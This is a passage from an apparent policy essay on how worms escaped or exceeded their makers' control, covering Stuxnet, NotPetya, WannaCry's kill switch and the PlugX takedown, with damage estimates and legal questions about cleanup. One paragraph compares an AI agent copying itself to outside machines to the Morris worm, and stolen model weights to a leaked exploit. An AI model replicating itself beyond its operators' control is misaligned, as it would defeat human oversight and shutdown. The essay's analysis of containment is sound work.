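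Langner argues that the worm could not have passed from the controllers to the engineer's computer, because an infected controller held only the payload, without the part of the worm that spreads. The worm also did not search the internet for computers to infect. In Langner's account, contractors who worked at Natanz carried infected laptops to their other clients and connected them to those clients' networks, where other contractors picked up the worm and spread it further. Some of these firms linked distant offices through private connections that ran over the internet, so the worm could cross continents while technically staying on a local network.

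The logs fit Langner's account better. They show the worm spreading from Behpajooh to the steel maker in April 2010, well before the summer, when the officials said it escaped. Langner (2011) found Symantec's tracing plausible when it was first published, but could not check it without access to the data. Kaspersky's later analysis of its own collection largely settles that doubt.

The evidence has gaps. The 12,000 traced infections are about an eighth of the number Symantec counted. A chain of infections that began at a supplier could in principle have passed into Natanz and out again, so the five starting points alone do not show that the worm spread without passing through the plant. The step from Behpajooh to the steel maker is better evidence, because there the largest known branch spread from one outside company to another. Langner's objection rules out only the path from controller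 to laptop, so an engineer may also have picked up the worm from another Windows computer at Natanz and carried it out.

The officials may have been repeating an early guess. By Sanger's own account, they briefed President Obama when they knew little, and he told them he did not think they had enough information. They also had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed someone else for what went wrong in a secret operation.

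If Sanger's account is correct, the makers set a boundary and a bug let the worm cross it. Their mistake would resemble that of Morris, who also built in a safeguard that didn't work as he expected, and better testing might have prevented it. On the other account, the makers set no such boundary. They infected companies outside the plant and relied on the worm's spread to carry it in, so contractors unknowingly determined where it went. Symantec calls the infections elsewhere "collateral damage" of the method and suggests that the makers may have thought them necessary. Langner goes further and concludes that the makers expected the worm to spread to bystanders, accepted this and wanted to watch, partly in the hope of finding nuclear sites they did not know about. He bases this on the fact that the worm reported the name and address of every machine it could.

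The makers of Stuxnet probably expected it to spread beyond the first companies, but not as far as it did. "Losing control" is slightly misleading because they gave up control over the worm's reach in exchange for access. But accepting some spread is different from choosing to infect 100,000 computers, and the contrast between March and May 2010 suggests that they could not have predicted the number. Kaspersky, whose evidence best supports the second account, still writes of "errors or design flaws" and says that the attackers lost control.

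### Whether harmless spread is an escape

Someone could object that Stuxnet didn't escape in any sense worth worrying about. Its makers restricted what it could do, and that restriction worked. If a program does nothing on machines it wasn't meant for, the number it enters hardly matters.

Stuxnet infections outside Natanz were harmless only as long as the worm's makers left those machines alone. Any copy that could reach the makers' servers could receive and run new code. Until the summer of 2010, the makers therefore had a way into tens of thousands of computers belonging to people who had no connection to Natanz and had never heard of the attackers.

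The spread also exposed the operation. Within three months of VirusBlokAda's report, Microsoft had patched the two previously unknown flaws that the worm used to spread, and the company responsible for the stolen certificates that made its files look legitimate had revoked them. Symantec and Langner had worked out much of what the payload did before the end of the year. The payload worked by making engineers blame their equipment, so it depended on secrecy. By losing control of where the worm went, its makers shortened the time they could control its effect. The exposure may not have ended the attacks at once. Obama ordered them to continue, according to Sanger, and Zero Day notes that the discovery made Iranian engineers distrust their computers. Langner speculates that someone among the makers saw a benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do.

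Sabotage programs that spread less stayed hidden for longer. In 2007 somebody uploaded a copy of the first Stuxnet version to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and no antivirus company understood what it was. A stronger example came to light only in 2026. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a program compiled in 2005 that corrupted the results of high-precision engineering software. It copied itself to other computers so that anyone who repeated a calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer, but it first checked for common security products and did not install itself if it found one. According to Zero Day, Symantec's researchers have since established that it falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, and outside experts think the target was Iran.

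Fast16 and Stuxnet were under development at the same time, since Zero Day points out that Stuxnet's makers were already registering its servers in November 2005. SentinelLABS dates fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if Stuxnet's history begins with its discovery. A sample of fast16 sat on VirusTotal for two years before a researcher noticed it, and he needed several more years and the help of AI to work out what it did. The comparison with Stuxnet is only suggestive, because the later Stuxnet versions also contained striking exploits that caught antivirus researchers' attention, and nobody knows how far fast16 spread.

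Finally, the spread gave other people Stuxnet's code, though this harm is easy to overstate. Duqu, a spying program found in 2011, was nearly identical to Stuxnet, but *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere) concluded that Duqu's creators either wrote Stuxnet or had access to its source code, which the escaped copies did not contain. Duqu is therefore better evidence that Stuxnet's makers reused their own work than that strangers copied it.

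But strangers could study the copies, and they still do. In September 2026 an unknown researcher published a reconstruction of the worm's source code (Tom's Hardware, *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code*). Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, raised the possibility that the researcher had used AI to rebuild it from copies already public. A couple of months earlier, WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) had described the code as a blueprint attackers could still follow.

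The reconstruction is probably of little use as a weapon, because the flaws that let Stuxnet spread were patched more than 15 years ago. Langner was more worried about the methods. The worm attacked the controllers through features that the manufacturer had included on purpose, and no quick patch can remove those. He thought a copy of the Natanz attack was unlikely, because its makers must have tested it on real centrifuges with real uranium gas, which takes the resources of a state. But power stations and chemical plants around the world use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker with a less precise goal could reuse the methods without most of the testing. Anyone who adapted the code could also remove the limits its makers had put in the payload.

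## NotPetya: losing control of the damage

NotPetya spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and made the data on infected computers unreadable wherever it went, whereas Stuxnet had spared most of the computers it entered. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) calls NotPetya the most damaging cyberattack in history and blames Russian military intelligence. The worm spread partly by using an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and lost.

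### The exploit that got out first

The NSA wrote the exploit, EternalBlue, for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it on 14 April 2017. The release contained close to 300 megabytes of material, including ready-to-run exploits for many versions of Windows, according to a report quoted by Snopes (2017). Halstead and Righetti (2026) write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the NSA had kept these tools secret for at least five years.

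EternalBlue worked without anyone clicking on anything, and it gave attackers extensive powers over some of the world's most widely used software. Halstead and Righetti argue that finding such an exploit is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm, so the leak gave that part to anyone who wanted to build one. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea, used EternalBlue four weeks after the leak. NotPetya used it about six weeks later. Microsoft had released a patch before either attack, but many computer owners had not installed it.

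The NSA lost a capability, the EternalBlue exploit, while Morris lost control of a program that was already running. An exploit stored in a file doesn't copy itself or enter any computer until somebody builds it into a program and releases it. That person decides how fast the program multiplies, where it goes and what it does. The original owner can't recall the exploit, because a stop command works only on running copies and nobody can make strangers delete a file they have downloaded. The main remedy is to patch the flaw, which depends on the owners of the vulnerable computers. Theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, would resemble the loss of EternalBlue, while an AI agent that copied itself to outside machines would be closer to the Morris worm.

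Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem in one way, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be copied and used by any number of people. Task & Purpose's *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities* quotes a 2019 New York Times report that other hackers had been picking up EternalBlue ever since the NSA lost control of it. Smith blamed governments for stockpiling flaws that they could not keep secret. Halstead and Righetti are less sure that disclosing every flaw would be better, because intelligence agencies also use exploits against criminals, terrorists and rival states.

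### From a tax program to the world's ports

NotPetya entered Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses there used to report their taxes. The security company ESET (2017) found a backdoor on M.E.Doc's server and concluded that the attackers had used the program's update system to send out the worm. Customers' computers installed the update automatically.

Inside a company's network, the worm used EternalBlue to enter computers that lacked Microsoft's patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. Crosignani and colleagues point out that this let it reach patched computers too, so one unpatched machine could expose an otherwise up-to-date network.

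ESET found that NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network, whereas WannaCry attacked computers across the internet. NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the private connections (VPNs) that foreign companies had to their branches or business partners there. Stuxnet probably crossed borders in much the same way.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian business, according to Halstead and Righetti. iTnews' *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million* (2017) reports that the company had to shut down systems at its container line, logistics firm and port terminals, which all exchanged data with one another. Maersk came close to losing all its data. One backup server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Over ten days, staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs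 while colleagues handled most shipments by hand.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's data and offers the key for money. Its makers took some of its code from Petya, a real ransomware program from 2016. The worm showed a fake disk check while it encrypted the disk, then displayed instructions for paying. But the makers had changed Petya's code so that payment could not restore anything. ESET found that the makers had no way to supply a working key, and that the ransom screen would not have accepted the characters in the key the worm generated. The worm also encrypted individual files separately, and this encryption was hard to reverse too, though ESET attributes that partly to programming mistakes.

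Attackers who want ransoms have a reason to keep the damage reversible, because victims stop paying once they learn that payment doesn't work. NotPetya's makers gave up the ability to reverse the damage, so they would have had no key to send to a particular hospital or company if they had regretted hitting it.

### What the victims lost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that the worm hit directly. They left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, as well as hospitals and government agencies, and ended up with eight large companies.

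| Company | Reported cost | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales disrupted |
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue and repairs at TNT Express, its European delivery business |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue and rebuilding of its systems |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Lost sales, plus $84 million to investigate and restore networks |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing halted at several sites |
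| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription services for hospitals down |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Sales delayed, outside experts hired |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully integrated |

These costs total $1.8 billion, of which Merck, FedEx, Maersk and Mondelez account for about 85 percent. The figures are the companies' own, and some are rounded up. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reports, for instance, that Maersk gave a range of $250 million to $300 million. Some of the losses were only delays. Mondelez blamed a 5 percent fall in quarterly sales on late shipping and invoicing (Fortune, 2017), and payment for a late shipment may still arrive a few months later.

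Other effects are harder to price. Merck had to borrow from a US government stockpile to meet demand for one of its vaccines (Mezher, 2017, *Merck*). Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), which announced charges that no court has tested. Prosecutors put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, TNT Express and a large drug maker, presumably Merck, at nearly $1 billion, though Merck and FedEx alone reported slightly more.

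The worm also hit companies in Russia. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions* names Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the Russian state, among the major victims. Crosignani and colleagues excluded Russian firms, so their $1.8 billion figure does not include Rosneft.

### Adding up the total

The usual figure for NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced it to Tom Bossert, then the Trump administration's most senior cybersecurity official, but found no public calculation behind it. Poorly supported damage estimates are common for worms. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates of the damage from the SoBig email worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

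Crosignani and colleagues provide the only academic estimate that Halstead and Righetti could find with a published method. Besides adding up the eight companies' costs, they measured what happened to 233 of those companies' customers. A medical equipment maker that shipped its goods with Maersk, for example, could be compared with a similar one that used a different shipping line. The estimate is the difference between two changes:

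effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is the average profitability (earnings before interest and taxes, divided by total assets) of the affected customers, and B is the average for similar firms in the same country, industry and size group. The subscript 1 stands for 2014 to 2016, and 2 for 2017 and 2018. Subtracting the change in B removes anything that affected both groups, such as a recession in their industry.

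On this measure, the customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the similar firms, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. The paper puts the lost profits at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and describes this estimate as conservative. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry suffered no fall in profits, presumably because they could buy from another one. The companies' own 320 suppliers showed no statistically significant loss.

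Direct and passed-on losses together come to $9.1 billion, which is close to Bossert's figure but only limited support for it. The estimate of 1.3 points has a standard error of 0.6, so a conventional 95 percent range runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the losses passed on to customers could have been much smaller or larger than $7.3 billion. The study also leaves out Ukraine and all governments, while Bossert's figure was supposed to cover all the damage.

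Halstead and Righetti give reasons why $9.1 billion could overstate the cost to society. When customers of a damaged firm buy from its rivals, the rivals gain some of what it loses. These gains can also inflate the estimate itself, because the comparison group may include firms that took business from the affected customers. But the study leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adding a rough allowance for the missing countries brings the total to about $17 billion.

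Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate based on Ukraine's losses. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million. Scaling that up according to other countries' infections and incomes gives a world total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" in the same article that quoted the minister. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study of customers and settle on an estimate on the order of $10 billion. That seems reasonable if it is read as no more precise than "probably between $3 billion and $20 billion".

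Dollar totals also understate the harm to Ukraine. If the minister was right, Merck alone lost more than all of Ukraine. But incomes in the other affected countries were often 10 to 20 times higher, so the same dollar loss hurt Ukrainians much more. One Ukrainian official said about 10 percent of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost are even weaker. Halstead and Righetti suggest $1 billion to $4 billion. They extrapolated the lower figure from an estimate that the attack cost English hospitals about £6 million, although a government estimate put the cost to the health service at £92 million. For the upper figure, they multiplied WannaCry's 230,000 or so infections by NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000. They treat the result as an upper figure because they assume WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

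That cost per infection depends on NotPetya having infected about 670,000 computers, a number based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. SecurityWeek reported only tens of thousands, which is probably too low, since Maersk alone reinstalled 49,000 machines. But the true number could still be well below 670,000. If NotPetya infected a tenth as many computers, the same method would put WannaCry's upper limit at around $40 billion.

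### How much worse it could have been

WannaCry and NotPetya both infected far fewer computers than they might have. WannaCry stopped early because a researcher found a kill switch in its code, and NotPetya did not use EternalBlue outside local networks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the worms, if released in 2017, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

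They made three rough extrapolations. WannaCry's infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for eight more hours on unpatched computers, the worm would have infected 24 million machines and cost about $210 billion. If a version of NotPetya had cost the world 0.5 percent of its GDP, the share the minister said Ukraine lost, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5 percent of the world's two billion computers, they calculated that replacing those machines at $500 each would have cost $25 billion, but their inputs give $50 billion.

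Halstead and Righetti think the largest of these numbers are too high. Growth slows as uninfected machines run out, and a longer outbreak gives people more time to patch and disconnect. Costs also rise more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. They therefore compared their results with three scenarios for a global ransomware worm from the insurance market Lloyd's, with costs ranging from $85 billion to $193 billion.

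The $100 billion estimate depends mostly on a judgement about which assumptions to trust. Lloyd's did not publish all its calculations, and its imaginary worm reaches each company through an email that somebody must open, so it might spread less widely than a worm using EternalBlue. The estimate is also for 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and defences have improved since. For a destructive worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

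The comparison with WannaCry, which had just spread across the internet, makes it fairly clear that NotPetya's makers had an exploit that could do the same but used it only inside local networks. Halstead and Righetti say a simple change would have removed this restriction.

### Did NotPetya escape?

If NotPetya's makers wanted to hurt companies all over the world, the worm did what they intended and did not escape their control. If they wanted to hurt only Ukraine and misjudged how far the worm would spread, they lost control of it. They may also have wanted to hurt Ukraine without caring who else suffered, in which case they hardly tried to control where the damage fell.

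The restriction on EternalBlue and the choice of M.E.Doc are the best evidence that the makers were aiming at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti conclude from the design that the makers meant to limit the damage to that country, and consider the harm to Russian companies unforeseen. Three days after the attack, ESET wrote that the makers had "apparently underestimated" how far the worm could spread, but the evidence it presented was about how the attackers had got into M.E.Doc's server. ESET seems to have inferred what the makers expected from how far the worm spread.

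An earlier attack gives that inference some support. On 18 May 2017, another program spread through M.E.Doc and used stolen passwords to move around company networks, but it stayed mostly in Ukraine and attracted little attention. ESET thought it was either a failure or a test. If the same people made both programs, the earlier attack could have led them to underestimate how far NotPetya would spread, because NotPetya used EternalBlue as well as stolen passwords and so could get much further inside a network.

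There is also good evidence that the attackers could have foreseen some of the damage abroad. Crosignani and colleagues say that the Ukrainian government required vendors in the country to use the tax software, so a multinational with a Ukrainian subsidiary was an obvious potential victim. The attackers also knew that an attack could spread through connections between companies. ESET reports that earlier in 2017 the same group had broken into another Ukrainian software company and used its VPN connections to enter the networks of several financial institutions. A few months later, NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the same type of connection.

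The payload also suggests that the makers were indifferent to whose computers it damaged. ESET's analysis of NotPetya describes no check of a computer's owner or country, and nothing like Stuxnet's check for the equipment at Natanz. The makers limited where the worm could look for new victims, but it treated any computer it reached through a company's network as a target, and they had no way to reverse the damage.

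US prosecutors favour this explanation. When they announced charges against six Russian officers, Assistant Attorney General John Demers accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage" for small tactical gains. This is a rival government's accusation, and it does not show what the officers expected. The prosecutors also allege that the same unit attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea less than eight months after NotPetya. If so, the unit kept using destructive malware despite the worldwide damage, though the later attack had a specific target.

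The evidence that NotPetya's makers intended wider harm is mostly circumstantial. They might have meant to hit foreign companies, since attacking those that paid taxes in Ukraine could have discouraged others from doing business there. But if they had wanted as much damage abroad as possible, they would have had little reason to keep the worm from using EternalBlue to spread over the internet. They might have wanted to hurt only foreign firms with Ukrainian branches, which would fit the code just as well. The damage to the Russian oil company Rosneft is only weak evidence against that, since a state might accept some losses at home.

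NotPetya's makers probably wanted to damage Ukraine, knew that some foreign companies would suffer too and did not care, but underestimated how many or how badly. Investigators cannot tell from the code how much foreign damage the makers expected, and would need their plans or messages. NotPetya escaped its makers' control only to the extent that it did more damage than they had been willing to cause.

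NotPetya's makers relied on limiting its reach to limit its damage. When it reached companies outside Ukraine, nothing in the payload protected them.

### Why recklessness is harder to govern than accident

People who cause an accident usually want to prevent another one. Shoch and Hupp added a monitoring program after theirs, and Morris tried to get a warning out. Better testing, advice and shared information can help people who already want to avoid harm.

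An attacker may knowingly put others at risk and gain from a worm while strangers bear most of the losses. If Ukraine lost $560 million and the eight companies lost $1.8 billion, anyone who counted only the harm to Ukraine would have ignored about three-quarters of these losses. A better estimate of the foreign damage would not do much to deter such an attacker unless other governments could make the attacker bear some of the cost.

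Halstead and Righetti list political repercussions and damage to a state's own companies or allies among the reasons for it not to release a worm. They add that these reasons carry less weight with governments that care little about their diplomatic standing, or during a conflict. Both conditions arguably applied to Russia in 2017, three years after it annexed Crimea.

Penalties for recklessness also require evidence of what the accused knew. Even the Cornell commission, which had files from Morris's computer account, had to infer some of his intentions. Outsiders have much less access to a military intelligence agency. The agency can deny involvement and, if that fails, call the foreign damage an accident. That claim is hard to disprove because the code can be the same whether the attackers were careless or unlucky.

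One way around this is to judge the program rather than its makers' state of mind. A rule could require anyone who releases a worm to include a check on the target before it does damage, a working way to stop it and a way to reverse the harm. Investigators could often tell from captured copies whether the makers had complied. NotPetya would have failed at least the first and last requirements. But a state that is indifferent to bystanders has little reason to follow such a rule unless breaking it has serious consequences for that state. The rule could also make sabotage seem acceptable when states are careful enough to include the safeguards.

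## Stopping a worm after release

None of the makers of the Morris worm, Stuxnet or NotPetya could stop every copy after release, so other people had to. Recall stops the running copies, patching blocks the worm from entering new machines, and removal deletes the copies from infected machines. Any one of these can succeed while the other two fail.

### Recall, patching and removal

A stop command ended the runaway Xerox worm but left about 100 computers down. Such a command doesn't repair the machines, and a new version of the worm can enter them again unless somebody also patches the flaw that let it in.

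A patch can protect computers from a worm without removing it from those already infected. Mackenzie points out in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, that a computer infected with WannaCry before its owner installed the patch will keep attacking others.

Removal without patching is often futile, as the administrator at Utah found when the Morris worm kept reinfecting his machine. A small change to the growth equation used for Code Red shows why. Suppose owners clean a fraction γ of the infected machines each hour but leave them unpatched, so the worm can infect them again:

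dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The outbreak dies out only if γ, the rate at which owners clean infected machines, is at least as large as β, the rate at which each infected machine initially infects others. Otherwise the number of infected machines settles at N(1 − γ/β), where N is the number of vulnerable machines. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours at first, a growth rate of 0.58 per hour. If hardly anyone was cleaning machines yet, β was also about 0.58, and owners would have had to clean infected machines within 1.7 hours on average to stop the growth. If they had taken 17 hours, about 90 percent of the vulnerable machines would have been infected at any given time.

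Patching lowers both N and β, but only if owners install the patches. Halstead and Righetti report that Microsoft introduced regular patching in 2003 because of the large number of worms. When it made patching the default in Windows XP the following year, the share of users who were up to date rose from 5 to 90 percent.

Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. During the outbreak, Microsoft also issued patches for Windows XP and another old system that it no longer supported. But Mackenzie found that more than 97 percent of detections at the time came from the newer Windows 7, which already had a patch.

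### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

On 12 May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw reports of ransomware in hospitals across the UK. A friend gave him a copy of the worm. When he ran it on a test system, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered the address.

In his account of the day, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), Hutchins explains that registering the address was routine. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. Once he registers one, infected computers contact his servers instead of the criminals', which lets him count them, warn the victims and look for a way to disable the malware.

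Hutchins didn't realise at first that he had disabled WannaCry by registering the web address. An analyst at another company was puzzled that a copy that had run before no longer would. An employee told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption, which caused some panic, but another researcher then posted that the registration had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the worm again to check. It did nothing while the address was working, but it encrypted his files when he blocked his test system from reaching the address.

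Each new copy of WannaCry first tried the address. It quit if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. Hutchins believes the makers meant this to frustrate researchers, and Mackenzie also finds that more likely than a deliberate off switch, though only the makers know. Some test systems answer every request a program sends, even to addresses that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered address suggests that somebody is studying the program. Another piece of malware, Necurs, tried five random addresses and quit if they all gave the same reply. WannaCry's makers instead used a single fixed address, so anyone who registered it could make copies all over the world quit.

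According to Halstead and Righetti, the address was registered about seven hours into the attack. The registration greatly slowed the encryption but did not quite end it, because copies that could not reach the address kept encrypting. Some network operators may have blocked the address for a time, which would have exposed the machines they were trying to protect.

The Observer-Reporter recounts that in the following days an angry criminal flooded the address with junk traffic, and that French police seized two of the servers behind it, believing they were part of the attack. The researchers later moved the address to Cloudflare, a company with enough capacity to keep it online.

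*WannaCry* (2017), a report by Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, estimated after two weeks that the switch had averted 16 million ransoms. By December, the company had counted about 900 million blocked attacks. The worm could attack one unpatched machine many times, so these counts of attempts don't show how many computers the switch saved. At least 100 million attempts were still arriving each month, which shows that removal had largely failed. The attempts continued partly because organisations set up new machines from old copies of Windows without the patch, and the worm reached them before the updates did.

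### Copies without a switch

Hutchins warned that somebody could remove the check and try again. The next day a version with a different address was spreading. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, registered that address too. Writing as msuiche in *WannaCry*, he reported that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version. The day after that, Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had registered a third address.

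This method works only while each new version has an address to register. Between October and December 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers with WannaCry. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the worm among them, and the original appeared only 40 times. He obtained 2,725 of the versions, which made up about 98 percent of the blocked attempts, and every one bypassed the kill switch. Somebody had edited the finished program instead of rebuilding it from source code, which suggests the original makers did not make the changes.

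The original was also still circulating. Jamie Hankins, who registered the first address with Hutchins, said the address blocked about 60 million attacks in June 2019. Sophos counted only attacks on its own customers, so the two counts are hard to compare.

Versions of the worm with no kill switch made millions of attacks, but nobody was reporting encrypted files. The part of the worm that held the encryption program was corrupt in all 2,725 versions, so they spread without doing anything else. This was luck, because the kill switch could be removed without breaking the encryption program. Anyone who had done that could have restarted the original attack on every machine that still lacked the patch.

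Mackenzie compares the broken versions to an unwanted vaccine, since the original worm passes over a machine that already has a copy. Kryptos Logic reads the code differently and thinks the worm attacks such machines anyway. Even if Mackenzie is right, the protection is poor, because the machine keeps attacking its neighbours and remains open to any other malware that uses the same flaw. Deliberately releasing a harmless worm to crowd out a harmful one would have the same problems.

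Conficker, which appeared in 2008, lasted even longer. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about ten million machines, more than 40 times as many as WannaCry. The Ukrainian criminals who released it wanted to control a large network of computers, but it spread further than they intended and attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". They never launched a major attack with it because they feared prosecution. Their restraint didn't remove the worm from any computers, though, and in 2019 Mackenzie was still using Conficker's traffic as a benchmark for long-lived worms.

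### PlugX, a worm without an operator

PlugX is a spying program that hackers linked to China have used since at least 2008. It lets them read, copy and delete files on infected computers. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda, which the FBI believes the Chinese government pays, made it spread on USB drives, probably to reach computers with no internet connection.

The worm hides a drive's contents in a concealed folder. When someone opens what looks like the drive, they start the worm, which copies itself to the computer and then shows them their files as usual. That computer infects any other drive plugged into it. Because the worm relies on this deception, defenders have no single vulnerability to patch.

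By early 2023 the PlugX worm had caused outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria, according to Szappanos in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*. The copies all contacted the same IP address. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia tried that address in September 2023, got no reply, and found that they could take it over for $7.

The Sekoia researchers had expected a few thousand infected computers. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), their own account, reports that their server instead received about 1,000 requests a second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted it each day, and over six months the total passed 2.5 million, spread across more than 170 countries. The daily figure is the better guide to how far the worm had spread, because many internet connections change address from time to time and the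 six-month total can count them more than once. Neither figure is a count of computers, since several can share one address.

The worm's operators could no longer command these machines through the old server, as SecurityWeek noted, but the copies kept spreading and contacting its address for commands. Whoever held the address could send them. The worm's encryption was weak and it could not verify who was sending commands, so a criminal could have taken over the whole network for $7 and used it for something worse. Sekoia's researchers worked out two ways to use the address to remove the worm.

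One way to remove the worm was to send a command that its makers had built in, which told it to delete itself. The server could send the same single reply to every infected computer, but this left the USB drives infected. The other way was to send a small program that cleaned both the computer and any infected drive plugged into it. This was more thorough but more intrusive, because it moved the owner's files back to their proper place and deleted data that the worm had gathered. Neither method could reach a computer that never went online or a drive that wasn't plugged in, which is why Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable".

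### Permission to clean other people's computers

Sekoia could delete the worm from computers all over the world, but it wasn't clear that it had the legal right to. US law, for example, prohibits knowingly sending a command to intentionally impair a program on someone else's computer without authorization. A command to delete malware arguably fits that description, even if the computer's owner would welcome the result. Police are also limited, because a warrant from their own courts doesn't give them authority over computers in other countries.

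Sekoia therefore let each country's authorities decide whether to remove the worm. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, a government that wanted it removed gave Sekoia a list of networks where this was allowed, and received access to the system for three months. Sekoia's server then sent the means of removal only to computers that contacted it from those networks. Sekoia asked for a list because location data can be misleading. A computer in one country may connect to the internet through another, so a government that approved every address apparently inside its borders might alter machines elsewhere.

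French authorities began the removals on 18 July 2024, with help from Europol, the European police agency. The Hacker News (2024) reported that about 100 victims in six European countries benefited in the first days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 were interested in removal, and ten went through with it. By late December the server had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses. That is nearly 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or infected drives kept reinfecting cleaned computers.

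The United States relied on a federal rule that allows one judge to authorise remote searches of illegally damaged computers if they are spread over at least five judicial districts. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an FBI agent told the judge that the FBI used the server in France to get each infected computer's address and sent the self-delete command only to those in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or copy their contents.

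The owners did not agree to this in advance. The FBI asked to delay telling them until January 2025, arguing that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. It then planned to notify them through their internet providers. A judge gave approval in place of the owners, much as a judge does when police search a house. In the other countries too, Sekoia obtained consent from the government rather than the owners.

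The judge issued nine 14-day warrants between August and the end of 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023, but the share of infected computers cleaned was probably higher, because one computer can use several addresses over a year. The FBI agent told the judge in December that numerous infected computers remained.

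It isn't clear whether Sekoia's total includes the American removals, but even if it doesn't, the two add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that had been contacting the server every day. The low total did not surprise Sekoia, because the countries that asked for removal were not the most infected ones, and some approved it for only a few networks. Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia had topped its list of infections. The legal procedure let each country decide, but if a government did nothing, people could still carry infected drives across its borders.

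### Who had the power, and who was lucky

| Worm | Who acted against it | What they used | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | Its makers | A stop command they had built in | About 100 crashed computers |
| Morris worm | Administrators and programmers | Patches, restarts and disconnection | Infection attempts a month later |
| WannaCry | A stranger | A check that the makers probably built for another purpose | Encrypted files, unpatched machines and altered versions |
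| PlugX | A company, then courts and governments | An address the operators no longer held, and their own delete command | Most of the infected computers, and the USB drives |

Only the Xerox worm stopped because its makers had planned a way to stop it. Hutchins had a routine for finding and registering such addresses, and an information-sharing service run by the British government's cyber security centre alerted him to the scale of the attack. But he was also lucky that the worm's makers had left such a simple way of stopping it. Kryptos Logic worries that strangers will be less willing to help in future if prosecutors treat harmless research as a crime.

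Sekoia was also lucky that PlugX's makers had given the worm a delete command for their own use, failed to secure it and then lost the address that controlled the worm. If PlugX had obeyed only orders signed with a secret key, Sekoia could have received its requests but not told it to delete itself. A stop signal that only the maker can send is useless once the maker disappears or refuses to help, so defenders have a better chance if anyone can send it. But a weakly protected signal is also dangerous, because the weakness that helped Sekoia would have let a criminal take command of PlugX. Morris faced a version of this choice when he decided how his worm should respond to other copies of itself.

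A sceptic about international control could point out that people contained most of these outbreaks quickly without a treaty. Administrators removed the Morris worm from most computers within three days, and WannaCry's first wave collapsed in an afternoon. No international body could have acted faster than Hutchins, who didn't need anyone's permission to register the web address that stopped it.

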